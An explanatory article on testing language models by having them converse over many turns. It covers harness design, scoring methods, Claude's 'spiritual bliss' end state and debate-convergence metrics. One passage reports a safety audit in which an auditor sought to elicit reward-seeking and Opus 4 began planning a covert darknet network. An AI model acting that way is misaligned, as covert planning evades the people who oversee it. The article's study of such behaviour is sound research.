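# Measuring language models by how they converse with one another

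## Conversation as a measuring instrument, and how it differs from judging answers

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer messages as an assistant would. Developers and outside researchers test these models to compare them and to find faults, and most of the tests score one answer at a time. The tester sends the model a prompt and grades its answer using an answer key, a human judge or another model. The model's score is its average grade over a few hundred or a few thousand prompts.

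In a smaller body of work, models write to one another, often for twenty or thirty turns, and researchers measure where the conversation ends, which speaker moves towards the other, and which habits appear or spread along the way. This kind of evaluation is a conversation test, and the software that runs it is also called a conversation harness. The score describes the whole exchange rather than any single message.

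A test with many turns does not necessarily measure conversation. *Evaluating LLM-based Agents for Multi-Turn Conversations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 250 works on testing models over several turns and found that they usually measured task completion, response quality, user experience, memory and planning, all of which concern how well an assistant serves a user. *TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark that compares the same model in short and long conversations, treats multi-turn ability as a separate dimension that single-turn tests miss. But in many multi-turn tests, the other side of the conversation is fixed text. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which looks for undesirable habits such as flattery, gives the tested model a real conversation up to some user message and has Claude Opus 4.6 check the reply against a list. For the next turn, the model gets the real conversation again,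 up to the next user message, so nobody ever responds to what the tested model wrote.

In a conversation test, each reply becomes the next speaker's input, so a slight tendency can build up or die out over the turns, and the tester doesn't know in advance which.

### Participants, prompts and the opening message

The simplest choice of participants is self-play, a conversation between copies of the same model. In mixed-play, different models talk to each other. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran both kinds on 20 controversial topics with seven models. They used self-play as a baseline for how a model's conversations develop with a copy of itself, and mixed-play to measure how a different partner changes them. Larger groups are possible too. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, put seven different models into one group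 chat and added an eighth that its host had already retired, to see how the others would respond. Every call to the eighth model returned an error notice, which went out to the group like any other message.

Each participant starts with a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation to give instructions, a persona or limits. El Kandoussi's prompt has two lines, one giving the model its nickname and one listing the nicknames of the others. Ko and Geiping's much more detailed prompt places the model in a "vibrant online discussion forum", asks for well-reasoned opinions, and tells one speaker that it "intrinsically" believes the case for (say) tuition-free college and the other that it believes the case against. Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, likewise gave two copies of a model opposing personas, and kept only conversations that began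 in disagreement, to study how disagreement ends.

The more instructions a system prompt contains, the more of the later behaviour may simply be compliance with them. Ko and Geiping therefore repeated the self-play runs with both speakers in the neutral role of "discussant", to check that their results did not come from the instruction to take sides.

The opening message can set a task, set a topic, or leave both open. El Kandoussi's groups mostly received a task, which was to build a food delivery app in three months on a budget of €50,000. Ko and Geiping's opening message on tuition-free college sets a topic by mentioning a benefit and a cost and asking what the other participant thinks. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a test with neither a task nor a topic in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the document on a model's testing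 that a developer publishes with it). Two copies of the model received some phrasing of "You may act freely in this open-ended context" and then talked to each other for 30 turns.

Researchers often call the opening message a conversation seed, which is easily confused with a random seed. A language model picks each word partly by chance, and the random seed is the number that fixes the chance element. Unlike a new opening message, a new random seed leaves the prompt unchanged.

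### Making one chat model talk to another

Chat models work with only one form of conversation, and it has no role for a colleague. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists the roles a message can have in the standard chat format: system for instructions, user for input from outside, assistant for the model's own earlier output, and tool for results from software the model has called. Every message has exactly one of these roles.

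The test software commonly gives each model the other model's words as user messages. When models A and B talk, the software sends A the opening message as a user message, and A writes a reply, which has the assistant role in A's record of the conversation. The software then copies that reply into B's record as a user message, and copies B's answer into A's record the same way. This creates two records of one conversation with the roles swapped, and in each record the model reading it is the assistant, answering what looks like a person. The two models need not have the same information. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models solve mazes together. At each turn, a model had the rules, the dialogue so far and its own copy of the maze, with roughly half of the cells hidden.

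When models talk with one another, they keep the habits that developers trained into them as assistants. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), from a project under Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that were supposed to talk about climbing. The first asked what kind of climbing the other did and offered to tailor some advice. The second replied that it didn't climb, but would gladly tailor a plan if the first would answer three questions. Both were acting as assistants, with no user to help. Any conclusion drawn from such a transcript about how models talk among themselves has to take that role into account.

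Another format avoids this by quoting the peer's response instead of having the peer address the model directly. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026), each call to a model contains a single user message with the background passage, the question, the model's own previous response, and then the response of a named peer. It also matters which parts of a response the model sees. The instructions in that study invite the model to take up the peer's reasoning, yet the quoted response contains only the peer's extracted answer. Simhi and colleagues did the reverse. Every message in their test ended with a choice of option A or B, which they removed so that the partner read only the argument.

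*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) gave models identical text, labelled either as their own earlier response or as a peer's, and separately moved the text to a different position in the message. Changing the label affected the answer much more than changing the position. Anything that tells a model who wrote a message (a name, a label, a recognisable style) is an identity cue, and the chat format supplies one even if the tester didn't intend it. Two studies that use the same models and opening message but different formats are therefore running different tests.

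### Turn order and the stopping rule

Two speakers can alternate, or they can both write at once in rounds. Simhi and colleagues used ten rounds. In each, both copies received everything from the earlier rounds and answered without reading each other's current message. This removes the advantage of speaking first, which can be large when speakers alternate. When Davidson and colleagues paired models of different strength, success in the maze depended heavily on which model opened the dialogue. Testers therefore need to run a mixed pair in both orders, or they will mistake an effect of position for an effect of the model. El Kandoussi shuffled the order throughout one series for the same reason.

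Most tests stop after a fixed number of turns. Ko and Geiping used 20, and Anthropic used 30. Davidson and colleagues allowed up to 50 but ended the conversation earlier if a speaker used an agreed completion phrase. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), where one model plays a user and another plays the assistant, the software prompts the simulated user after every reply to say whether the conversation should end.

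Giving every conversation the same length makes runs easy to compare turn by turn, but it also forces the models to continue after they have run out of things to say. Anthropic found that 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation. This result reflects the model, since other Claude models ended in other ways, but presumably also the test, which gives neither speaker a way to stop.

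### Scoring, and what to count

A finished conversation is a pile of text, and there are several ways to get numbers out of it.

One way to measure a conversation is to use embeddings. A separate, much smaller model turns each message into a list of numbers, which act as the coordinates of a point. This model is trained to place texts with similar meanings near each other. Ko and Geiping used lists of 384 numbers. The conversation then becomes a path through space, with one step per message. Two messages about school uniforms will be close together whatever they argue, so Ko and Geiping subtracted the average of all messages on a topic from each message on that topic. This leaves the differences that come from the model, the role and the partner.

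A conversation's endpoint is its state in the last turns. Ko and Geiping define it as the position of the final message, but a tester can describe it equally well by topic or style. If one model's conversations repeatedly reach the same endpoint region from different starts, that region is an attractor, a term from the mathematics of systems that settle down.

The distance between two models' endpoints gives a first measure of how a partner affects a model. Ko and Geiping calculate the percentage by which this distance is smaller when the models talk to each other (mixed play) than when each talks to itself (self-play) on the same topic. If the endpoints lie 1.0 apart in self-play and 0.75 apart in mixed play, the distance has shrunk by 25%. The average over their 17 pairs was 23.6%. This measures convergence, meaning growing similarity between speakers whatever its cause. It does not show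 which model moved, or whether either conformed by adopting its peer's position because the peer held it.

A second way is to have a person or a model label each message from a fixed list of behaviours. El Kandoussi's list includes making small talk, taking the lead, commenting on the conversation itself and agreeing. Two models from different companies labelled all 13,786 messages, and a label counted only if both gave it. In *Beyond Final Outcomes*, Jiang and Peng (2026) split each output into single claims to track which claims spread from one agent to another, which are new and which drop out.

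One can also ask the speakers themselves. After every turn, Ko and Geiping showed each model the whole conversation so far and asked it to rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

These methods sometimes disagree. In Ko and Geiping's debates, Grok's messages came to resemble the opposing speaker's in embedding space, while the stated positions stayed apart. Both results are correct, so a claim that the models converged is incomplete unless it specifies in what respect.

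The independent unit for the summary statistic is the run, meaning one complete conversation. Messages within a run are not independent, because each speaker has read what came before. El Kandoussi's 13,786 messages come from 208 runs across 12 conditions, and the small number of runs in each condition, between 11 and 21, limits what a comparison between two conditions can show. Anthropic ran 200 conversations per model and measured the share in which a given topic dominated or a given end state appeared. Simhi and colleagues removed randomness and varied the scenarios instead, using up to 300 for each model and dataset.

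### Three uses for a group of models

Researchers have had models exchange messages for years, mostly for purposes other than measurement. The shared vocabulary can be confusing, especially the word "debate", which can mean three different things.

The first use of conversation between models is to improve an answer. Several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, and the researcher keeps the final answer. This is what "multi-agent debate" usually means. Yilun Du and colleagues made it well known in 2023 with results on reasoning and factual accuracy, and many papers followed.

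The second is grading, in which a language model judges the output of other models, a practice called LLM-as-judge. The early reference point is 2023 work by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, in which model judges agreed with human evaluators up to 80% of the time. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues argued for panels of judges from several model families, to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. Chi-Min Chan and colleagues had earlier tried judges that discuss an answer before they grade it. In an older idea, from Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in 2018, two models argue opposite sides in front of a judge who picks the winner. The hope is that a judge can follow an argument about a question too hard to settle unaided.

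In the third use, the researcher studies the behaviour itself. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) explicitly contrasts this with earlier work, which used debate to produce better outputs. The setup is familiar, with two debaters, a moderator and several rounds on topics from an online forum for changing people's minds. But Reza records three things, none of which requires a winner: how far each debater's stance moved between the start and the end, how similar the final stances are, and how the variety of arguments changes from round to round.

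### One exchange, three records

An invented example shows how much the three uses differ on the same text. A shop sells notebooks at €3 each and gives every third one free. Seven notebooks cost €15, because the third and the sixth are free. Model A opens with €15. Model B replies that it must be €12, because one free notebook for every two makes three free ones and leaves four to pay for. In the third turn A apologises and accepts €12, and in the fourth B confirms it.

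A researcher who runs this exchange as multi-agent debate scores the final answers. Both are €12, which is wrong, so the final accuracy is zero. One of the two answers was right before the exchange, so the researcher concludes only that the debate did harm.

A judge grades messages. If it gives the four messages 9, 3, 2 and 3 out of ten, and a person gives them 10, 2, 1 and 2, the two agree on which was best. Over many such cases, the rate of agreement shows how far to trust the judge. That rate does not take into account that A wrote both the best message and the worst.

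The third turn is notable for a conversation test because it is the only point at which a speaker who had stated a position had just read a contrary one. At that single opportunity to change position, A switched to B's answer.

One run is very little evidence. Suppose the tester repeats it 20 times with new random seeds and the same two opening answers, and A gives way in 14 runs. In the other six, A holds firm, so B is contradicted in the fourth turn, and B gives way in three. The rates are 70% for A and 50% for B, but the comparison is unfair because A was challenged in every run, while B was challenged only when A had kept its answer and probably argued for it better. To judge which model is more pliable, the tester needs another 20 runs in which B opens.

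The same invented runs can also yield the kind of statistic that Simhi and colleagues use. They mark every point in a conversation as agreement or disagreement, pool all the runs, and count how often one state follows the other. Let *b* be the share of disagreements that turn into agreement by the next turn, and *a* the share of agreements that turn back into disagreement. All 20 runs are in disagreement after the second turn and six still are after the third, which makes 26 disagreements followed by another turn. Of these, 14 turned into agreement in the third turn and 3 in the fourth, so *b* is 17/26, or 0.65. Now suppose that in one of the 14 runs where A gave way and switched to €12, B then recalculated in the fourth turn and switched to €15. Then one of the 14 agreements turned back into disagreement, so *a* is 1/14, or 0.07.

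These two numbers can be used to forecast the share of runs in agreement, assuming that the next state depends only on the present one (a first-order Markov process). The share climbs towards *b*/(*a* + *b*), here 90%, and the remaining gap is multiplied at each step by 1 − *a* − *b*, here about 0.27. The forecast is 65% after the third turn and 83% after the fourth, compared with 70% and 80% in the invented data. On real conversations, across three models and five sets of scenarios, Simhi and colleagues found that such forecasts missed the observed agreement rate by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a constant guess.

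The pooled figure counts A giving in to B and B giving in to A as the same event, so a tester who wants to know the direction of influence still has to keep separate counts. In one run, B changed its answer even though nobody had contradicted it, so some changes of position have nothing to do with the other speaker's disagreement.

### When there is no right answer

Instead of the notebooks, A and B could discuss whether a town should close its main street to cars. A argues for closing it, B argues against it, and A comes to agree with B.

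| Use of the models | What the researcher keeps | Notebooks | Closing the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent debate | Final answer, compared with the key | 0 of 1 correct | No key, so no accuracy |
| LLM-as-judge | A grade for each message, compared with a person's | 9, 3, 2, 3 | Grades are possible, but people disagree about the verdict |
| Conversation test | Changes of position after disagreement, and their direction | 1 of 1, from A's view to B's | 1 of 1, from A's view to B's |

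When models judge answers, the criterion is agreement with a human verdict, and any interaction between the models is a means to that end. If a single judge did equally well, one would drop the discussion and save the money. A conversation test uses the interaction itself as data, so it needs no verdict from anyone.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tests how models judge answers to questions on which people disagree. The questions range from moral dilemmas to whether live music is better than recorded music. Where counts of human answers were available, the researchers generally kept only questions on which no more than 70% of people gave the same answer. The five models tested were fairly neutral when they answered the questions directly, but they took a side far more often when they judged two opposing answers or in debates decided by a model. A model's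 verdict as a judge is therefore a poor guide to how it would answer the same question directly, and there is no obvious reason why it should be a better guide to what the model would do in a long conversation.

They also found that the judges of the debates tended to keep the stance they had started with, whichever models were arguing. Someone who wants debate to produce better verdicts would consider this a failure, because the arguments had little effect, but in a conversation test it is an ordinary result, a rate of position change close to zero.

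The same experiment can be used both to judge answers and to measure conversation, depending on what one does with the record. Davidson and colleagues' mazes have right answers, and their main result is a task score. Most models did worse with a copy of themselves as partner than alone, although the partners had the whole map between them, half each. To explain the drop, Davidson and colleagues labelled how the speakers in the dialogues had established a common understanding of the map. In one dialogue, the first speaker wrote coordinates as row and column and the second read them as column and row, but neither noticed because the start and goal lay on the diagonal.

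Conversation tests also tend to use models at the end, as coders. Like a judge, a coder reads a transcript and returns labels or numbers, but it records what happened rather than rating how good it was. For example, a coder might label a message as praising the partner, and researchers can check that label against a human reader's. Some measures combine coding and judging. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, score how engaged the speakers in a debate are by how far their stances shift, weighting each shift by a model judge's grade for the reasoning behind it. A more lenient judge would therefore give the same debate a higher engagement score.

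## The view that conversation shows a lasting tendency of each model

One reading of these tests is that each model has its own conversational habits, which are too faint to notice in a single answer but become visible over twenty or thirty turns with little outside direction. If so, conversations between copies of one model should end in roughly the same way even when they start differently, and other models given the same starts should produce different endings. A model should also keep some of its habits when its partner is a different model. There is evidence for all three predictions, though some of it is much stronger than the rest.

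### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

The best-known result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them very open prompts, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then expressed gratitude to each other at length, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji, or blank messages. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training for it.

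Later accounts sometimes apply the 90% figure too broadly. Ko and Geiping, for example, use it for the whole progression from philosophy to symbols, but Anthropic gives it only for the philosophy and says "most" for what came afterwards.

Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, an average of 96 times. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them and "dance" in 99%. These percentages are better evidence of a tendency than the averages, because a single conversation can distort an average. The spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of the 3,000 uses, and more than four-fifths of the conversations contained none.

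In Anthropic's automated safety audits, Opus 4 reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions, even though it had been given a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. In one of these interactions, where the auditor was trying to draw out dangerous reward-seeking, Opus 4 began by planning a covert network with darknet nodes and dead drops, and ended with lines about a gateless gate and a title of the Buddha. Anthropic had not observed any comparable state.

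In *Claude Finds God*, a 2025 magazine interview, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, two of the Anthropic staff who ran such experiments, both say their main surprise was that the prompt mattered less than they had expected. Bowman had written prompts meant to reproduce a different kind of AI conversation circulating online, full of prophecies about the end of the world. They produced almost none of that, and the bliss state kept appearing instead. He said a prompt could steer two copies to another subject, but once they had finished with it, they would start expressing gratitude for the discussion and go on from there.

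When Anthropic let the copies of Opus 4 end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other warmly, but the conversation typically hadn't turned spiritual. The subject and the warmth therefore look like tendencies of the model, while the spirals and the silence also depended on a test that kept the conversation going.

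### The same test on other Claude models

One model's odd habit could be an accident of the test. The comparison of models in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is better evidence. It uses the 200 open-ended conversations per model. Where the table gives no percentage, Anthropic shows the share only in a chart.

| Model | Most common topic | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, 72% | – |
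| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, 50% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange, 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, 50% | Circular talk about being unable to stop, 55% |

With 200 independent runs, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the difference between 66% and 57% could be chance. Consciousness dominated 72% of conversations for Sonnet 4 but fewer than 5% for either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview, a difference too large to be chance. All of these models started from the same kind of instruction and talked for the same number of turns, so the difference must come from the models.

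The size of the difference depends on how one divides the categories. Mythos Preview's "uncertainty" is mostly about its own experience, and it typically opens by asking the other copy what its experience is like right now. Another reader might classify that as consciousness. Anthropic doesn't explain in that part of the card how it sorted the conversations.

The emoji counts don't have this problem, and they vary even more. Opus 4.1 used 1,306 per conversation on average, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 0.2. Older models used stars and infinity signs, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used waving hands and thumbs up, and Mythos Preview preferred waving hands, seedlings and a handshake. In one conversation, two copies of Mythos Preview discussed whether their uncertainty was genuine or performed, wrote a sonnet about it, and then spent many turns trying to let each other have the last word.

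In another test in the same card, a user sends only the word "hi", again and again. In one-off trials, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote irritated replies and then said it would stop responding, Opus 4 gave a fun fact for each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Anthropic studied only Mythos Preview at scale. It usually remarked on the pattern for about seven turns, then began a serial story or a similar game, developed it over 50 to 100 turns, and finally replied with only single emoji or "hi". The user's repeated "hi" can't explain why one model writes parodies and another gives number facts. Whatever accumulates over those turns must come from the model's own earlier messages, which fits the idea of a built-in tendency rather well.

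However, a tendency that repeats across hundreds of runs of one trained version may not carry over to its successor. The bliss ending appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations but in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Anthropic writes of distinct "personalities" but adds that it is unclear when these deserve the name and when they are just trained habits of style. The distinction makes little difference for predicting the next conversation. With all the models, two copies that invented a small task for themselves usually dropped it within a few turns.

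It is not clear whether the newest Claude models have end states of their own. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), Claude Opus 5 (July), and Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September) list no section on self-interactions in their tables of contents. All three still include a model welfare assessment, the kind of section in which the bliss finding first appeared.

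### Debates with a topic and two sides

Anthropic's tests cover one developer's models, each talking only to a copy of itself. Ko and Geiping used models from six developers and also paired different models with each other. Their topics range from school uniforms and zoos to the death penalty. The model arguing for a position and the model arguing against it receive matching statements of their own side, so neither has more information than the other.

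Most of the models were small or already old by late 2026, and several were both. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 date from 2025. Haiku, the two GPT models and Nemotron 3 Nano are small or cheap members of their families. Qwen 3.5 is newer, but the study used only its Flash and 9-billion-parameter versions. Claude Opus 4.5, the one large Claude model, was too expensive for the full design, so it talked only to itself, for just 10 turns.

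In self-play, conversations start close together in embedding space and then separate by model. To measure this, Ko and Geiping take a model's final messages, remove the average for each topic, and compute their spread *W*, the average squared distance from their centre. The separation score is the average squared distance between these messages and those of the nearest other model, divided by *W*. It ranges from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping treat a score above one as a sign that a model has its own region.

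Unfortunately, the score is practically always above one. The average squared distance between the points of two clouds equals the spread of the first, plus the spread of the second, plus the squared distance *D*² between their centres. Dividing by the first spread gives

1 + (*W*₂ + *D*²) / *W*₁

which can't fall below one. Two models with exactly the same distribution of endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that.

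The published figures still allow a fairer check, using GPT-4o mini and its nearest neighbour, Gemini Flash. Their spreads are 0.143 and 0.072, and working backwards from the score gives a squared distance between their centres, *D*², of about 0.078. If the two models had the same tendency, chance alone would produce a *D*² of about 0.011 with 20 endpoints each. The observed figure is seven times as large, so the centres do seem to differ. But the distance between them is smaller than the typical distance of a GPT-4o mini endpoint from its own centre, and the two sets of endpoints overlap a good deal.

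A second statistic, the silhouette score, supports the same modest conclusion. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer points lie to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gives 0.066, which is weak, but at most about one in 1,000 random relabellings would be expected to do as well. Grouping them by topic gives −0.032. Ko and Geiping conclude that the model organises the endpoints more than the topic does, but they had already subtracted each topic's average, so grouping by topic was unlikely to score well.

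An attractor should also draw conversations with different starts together. Only three of the eight models, Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen, had their 20 conversations closer together at the end than at the beginning. For the other five, the conversations had spread out, by about half in Haiku's case. A model's conversations are recognisable at the end, but they haven't all arrived at the same place, so the term "attractor" somewhat overstates the pattern.

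Ko and Geiping checked these regions in three ways. The models still separated when both speakers were neutral discussants, and selected debates repeated three times with new random seeds ended in similar regions. Ko and Geiping support both results with a plot rather than a statistic. In the third check, a different embedding model gave largely the same pattern of which pairs converge. These checks don't rule out an effect of the opening message, because all three kept the same openings, and informal experiments with varied openings show a less clear pattern.

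### Who moves towards whom

If these regions reflect real tendencies, they should have some effect on conversations between two different models. Ko and Geiping measure this with four points per topic. A and B are the final messages of two models when each talks to a copy of itself, and A′ and B′ are their final messages when they talk to each other.

- Pair contraction is 1 − |A′B′| / |AB|, the share of the original distance that has disappeared.
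- Partnerward pull on A is (A′ − A)·(B − A) / |AB|². It keeps only the part of A's movement that points towards B. Zero means no movement in that direction, and 1 means that A got as far as B's usual endpoint.
- Dominance of A over B is the pull on B minus the pull on A.
- Off-axis drift is the distance from A′ to the line through A and B, divided by |AB|.

In a two-dimensional example, A is at (0, 0) and B is at (1, 0), and the mixed conversation ends with A′ at (0.3, 0.4) and B′ at (0.6, 0.1). A has moved 0.3 of the way towards B, so the pull on A is 0.3. B has moved 0.4 of the way towards A, so the pull on B is 0.4. Dominance of A over B is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, which means A drew B slightly more than B drew A. The off-axis drifts are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B.

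The two new endpoints differ by 0.3 in each direction, so they are √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 apart. Contraction is therefore about 0.58. If both endpoints had stayed on the line, contraction would have been 0.7. Two models can thus move a long way towards each other's usual endpoints and still finish far apart.

This happened often in the real debates. Contraction averaged 23.6%, and the pulls were larger. Contraction ranged from 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok with Gemini Flash, a pair that ended slightly further apart than in self-play.

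| Model | Average pull | Late messages in self-play |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | Near-identical paraphrases of one generic paragraph |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | Slogans, repeated word for word |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | Repeated declarations of agreement |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | No example given |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | Mutual appreciation with less and less content |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | No example, because of technical errors |
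| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | Remarks on the conversation's own pattern |

(The examples come from single conversations, and the one for Gemini comes from the smaller Flash Lite.)

Haiku moved least, and on average its partners moved 0.63 of the way towards its usual endpoint. Ko and Geiping call Haiku the clearest attractor of the group and GPT-4.1 nano the most malleable. The claim about nano has little support, because nano was paired with only one model, GPT-4o mini, from the same developer. Its figure of 0.665 may reflect that pairing as much as nano itself.

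The other six models met in all 15 possible pairs, and the results are more orderly than Ko and Geiping point out. The models can be ranked so that the higher-ranked one dominates in every pair. From most to least dominant, the order is Haiku, Qwen, GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash, Grok, Nemotron. If the direction in each pair were a coin toss, such a consistent ranking would be possible only about 2% of the time. The pairing of Grok and Qwen also appears twice in the results, and Qwen dominates both times, by 0.23 and 0.26. This is what one would expect if influence were a stable property of each model.

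There are reasons to be cautious about this view. In four of the 15 pairs, including Haiku and Qwen, the confidence interval for dominance includes zero. The results also depend heavily on the order of averaging. Ko and Geiping compute everything topic by topic and then average. When they averaged the endpoints first, mean contraction rose to 44%, and the direction of dominance reversed in 7 of their 17 comparisons. Their preferred method is better, because averaging first cancels real differences between topics, but a property of the models should be less sensitive to this choice. Noise in the self-play endpoints can also produce a positive pull when there is no influence.

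A large pull by one model may do little to bring the two closer together. In Haiku's debates with Nemotron, Haiku's dominance was 0.54, the largest in the study, but contraction was 4%. Nemotron moved well along the line towards Haiku's usual endpoint, yet the two finished almost as far apart as when each talked to itself. Most of the remaining distance must lie off that line.

Across all pairs, off-axis drift averaged 0.82. As a baseline, Ko and Geiping replaced each mixed-play endpoint with the same model's self-play endpoint on another topic, and the drift was still 0.75. Nearly all of the drift is therefore a model's ordinary variation from topic to topic, rather than evidence that mixed conversations go somewhere new. Gemini Flash drifted clearly further than its baseline, as did GPT-4o mini and Qwen to a lesser extent, while Haiku, Grok and Nemotron hardly differed from theirs.

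### Habits that carry over

Positions in a space of 384 dimensions are hard to interpret, so Ko and Geiping also looked at what the messages contain. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to score every message for traits such as agreement, flattery and meta-commentary (remarks about the conversation itself). In self-play, Haiku scored 0.33 for meta-commentary on a scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen was next highest at 0.12. Grok agreed least and rebutted most. Nemotron combined very intense language with high agreement.

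Haiku's habit grows during the conversation. Its average score for meta-commentary was 0.07 in the first three turns and 0.48 in the last three.

Ko and Geiping measure a model's effect on its partners by trait transfer, defined as a partner's average score when talking to that model minus the partner's average when talking to a copy of itself. Haiku raised its partners' meta-commentary by 0.15, and no other model raised it by more than 0.04. Partners' flattery rose most when they talked to Gemini Flash Lite (0.12), Qwen (0.10) and GPT-4o mini (0.08).

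In a debate about banning mobile phones, Haiku pointed out that the two speakers had shifted from arguing to solving problems together, and asked whether they had really tested their consensus. Gemini Flash Lite praised the insight and began analysing the conversation in the same way. When the same Gemini model debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, the debate turned into an exchange of compliments, and by the later turns each was calling the other's dedication inspiring.

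Some of this transfer may occur simply because models answer each other's questions. If one speaker asks whether the discussion is going in circles, a relevant answer has to be about the discussion, and the coder will count it as meta-commentary. Other changes are harder to explain this way. In the examples Ko and Geiping plot, Haiku's partners also moved towards its use of bold type, which answering its questions would not have required.

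The strongest single piece of evidence for a lasting tendency is that Anthropic's test and Ko and Geiping's both found that Haiku 4.5 often talks about the conversation itself, even though the researchers used different prompts and scoring methods. In Anthropic's test, two copies of the model had no topic or roles and were invited to act freely, and the conversation itself was the main subject in half of the runs. In Ko and Geiping's, the model had a policy topic, a side to argue and a system prompt about an online forum, and it commented on the conversation far more than any other model. This is the kind of agreement needed to support the view, though it covers only one model.

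Conversations also drift in ways that are not specific to any one model. Averaged over all of Ko and Geiping's conversations, agreement rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones, and positive sentiment rose from 0.16 to 0.48, while rebuttals fell from 0.16 to 0.06. A tester who observed only one model becoming friendlier over 20 turns could easily mistake this general drift for a trait of that model.

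The stances that the models reported after each turn follow another pattern, but they too show a baseline specific to each model. With neutral roles and a copy as partner, each model settled at its own level, Grok on the supportive side of the midpoint and Haiku below it. Self-play did not generally push models to an extreme. When the models had sides to defend and a different partner, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften towards neutral from both sides. GPT sometimes went further and became more supportive while playing the opposer. Grok stayed strongly supportive to the end. Ko and Geiping got very similar answers when they asked how correct each statement was instead of whether the model agreed with it.

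### Why a conversation might settle

The most common explanation is that small biases grow over the course of a conversation. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed this for the bliss state in 2025. He suggested that a model leans slightly towards warmth, its copy responds a little more warmly, and this repeats with each turn. Bowman and Fish discuss the idea at length, and Bowman thinks it is about right. In his account, fine-tuning teaches the models to make conversations warmer and more curious, and fifty rounds of this produce mantras and spiral emoji.

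Compounding makes this plausible. If every reply is 10% more effusive than the last, effusiveness almost doubles after seven replies and grows 17-fold after 30. If every reply is 10% less effusive, only 4% remains after 30. Two models whose first answers are nearly indistinguishable could therefore end up very different. These numbers are invented, but they fit two real observations. Opus 4 usually stopped short of the bliss state when it could leave after about seven turns, and Haiku's meta-commentary was rare at the start of a debate and common at the end.

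Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, objected that if each copy exaggerates the other, the conversation should become more and more manic, but it calms down and ends in near silence. Kyle Fish agreed that simple amplification would not predict this. He said it would not predict the earlier steps either, because a conversation that amplified its interest in consciousness should just become deeper and deeper philosophy, whereas these conversations go through several distinct phases. The "hi" test is also hard to explain by simple amplification, since Mythos Preview's stories grew for dozens of turns with nobody reflecting anything back.

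A language model tends to continue the patterns already in its context, so a phrase that has appeared several times becomes more likely to appear again. Ko and Geiping cite 2025 work by Zhilin Wang and colleagues in which a single model, repeatedly paraphrasing its own output, fell into a cycle between two versions. In Ko and Geiping's own debates, vocabulary shrank steadily over the turns. The overlap in wording between consecutive messages reached roughly 0.67 to 0.85 for GPT, Gemini and Nemotron, on a scale where 1 is identical, but only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude. Repetition could explain why so many conversations end in a loop, but not why one model repeats compliments and another repeats slogans.

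A third proposal starts from the assistant character that developers train into a chat model. In a 2025 essay, the pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist argued that nobody fully defined this character, so the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. Ko and Geiping apply this idea to self-play, suggesting that without a human to respond to, the character may slide into whatever its training reinforced most. They cite Christina Lu and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in a model's internal activity along which it moves away from the assistant character in long conversations, especially ones that reflect on the model itself. The Claude conversations are mostly of this kind, so the finding suggests that the same thing may happen in them but does not demonstrate it.

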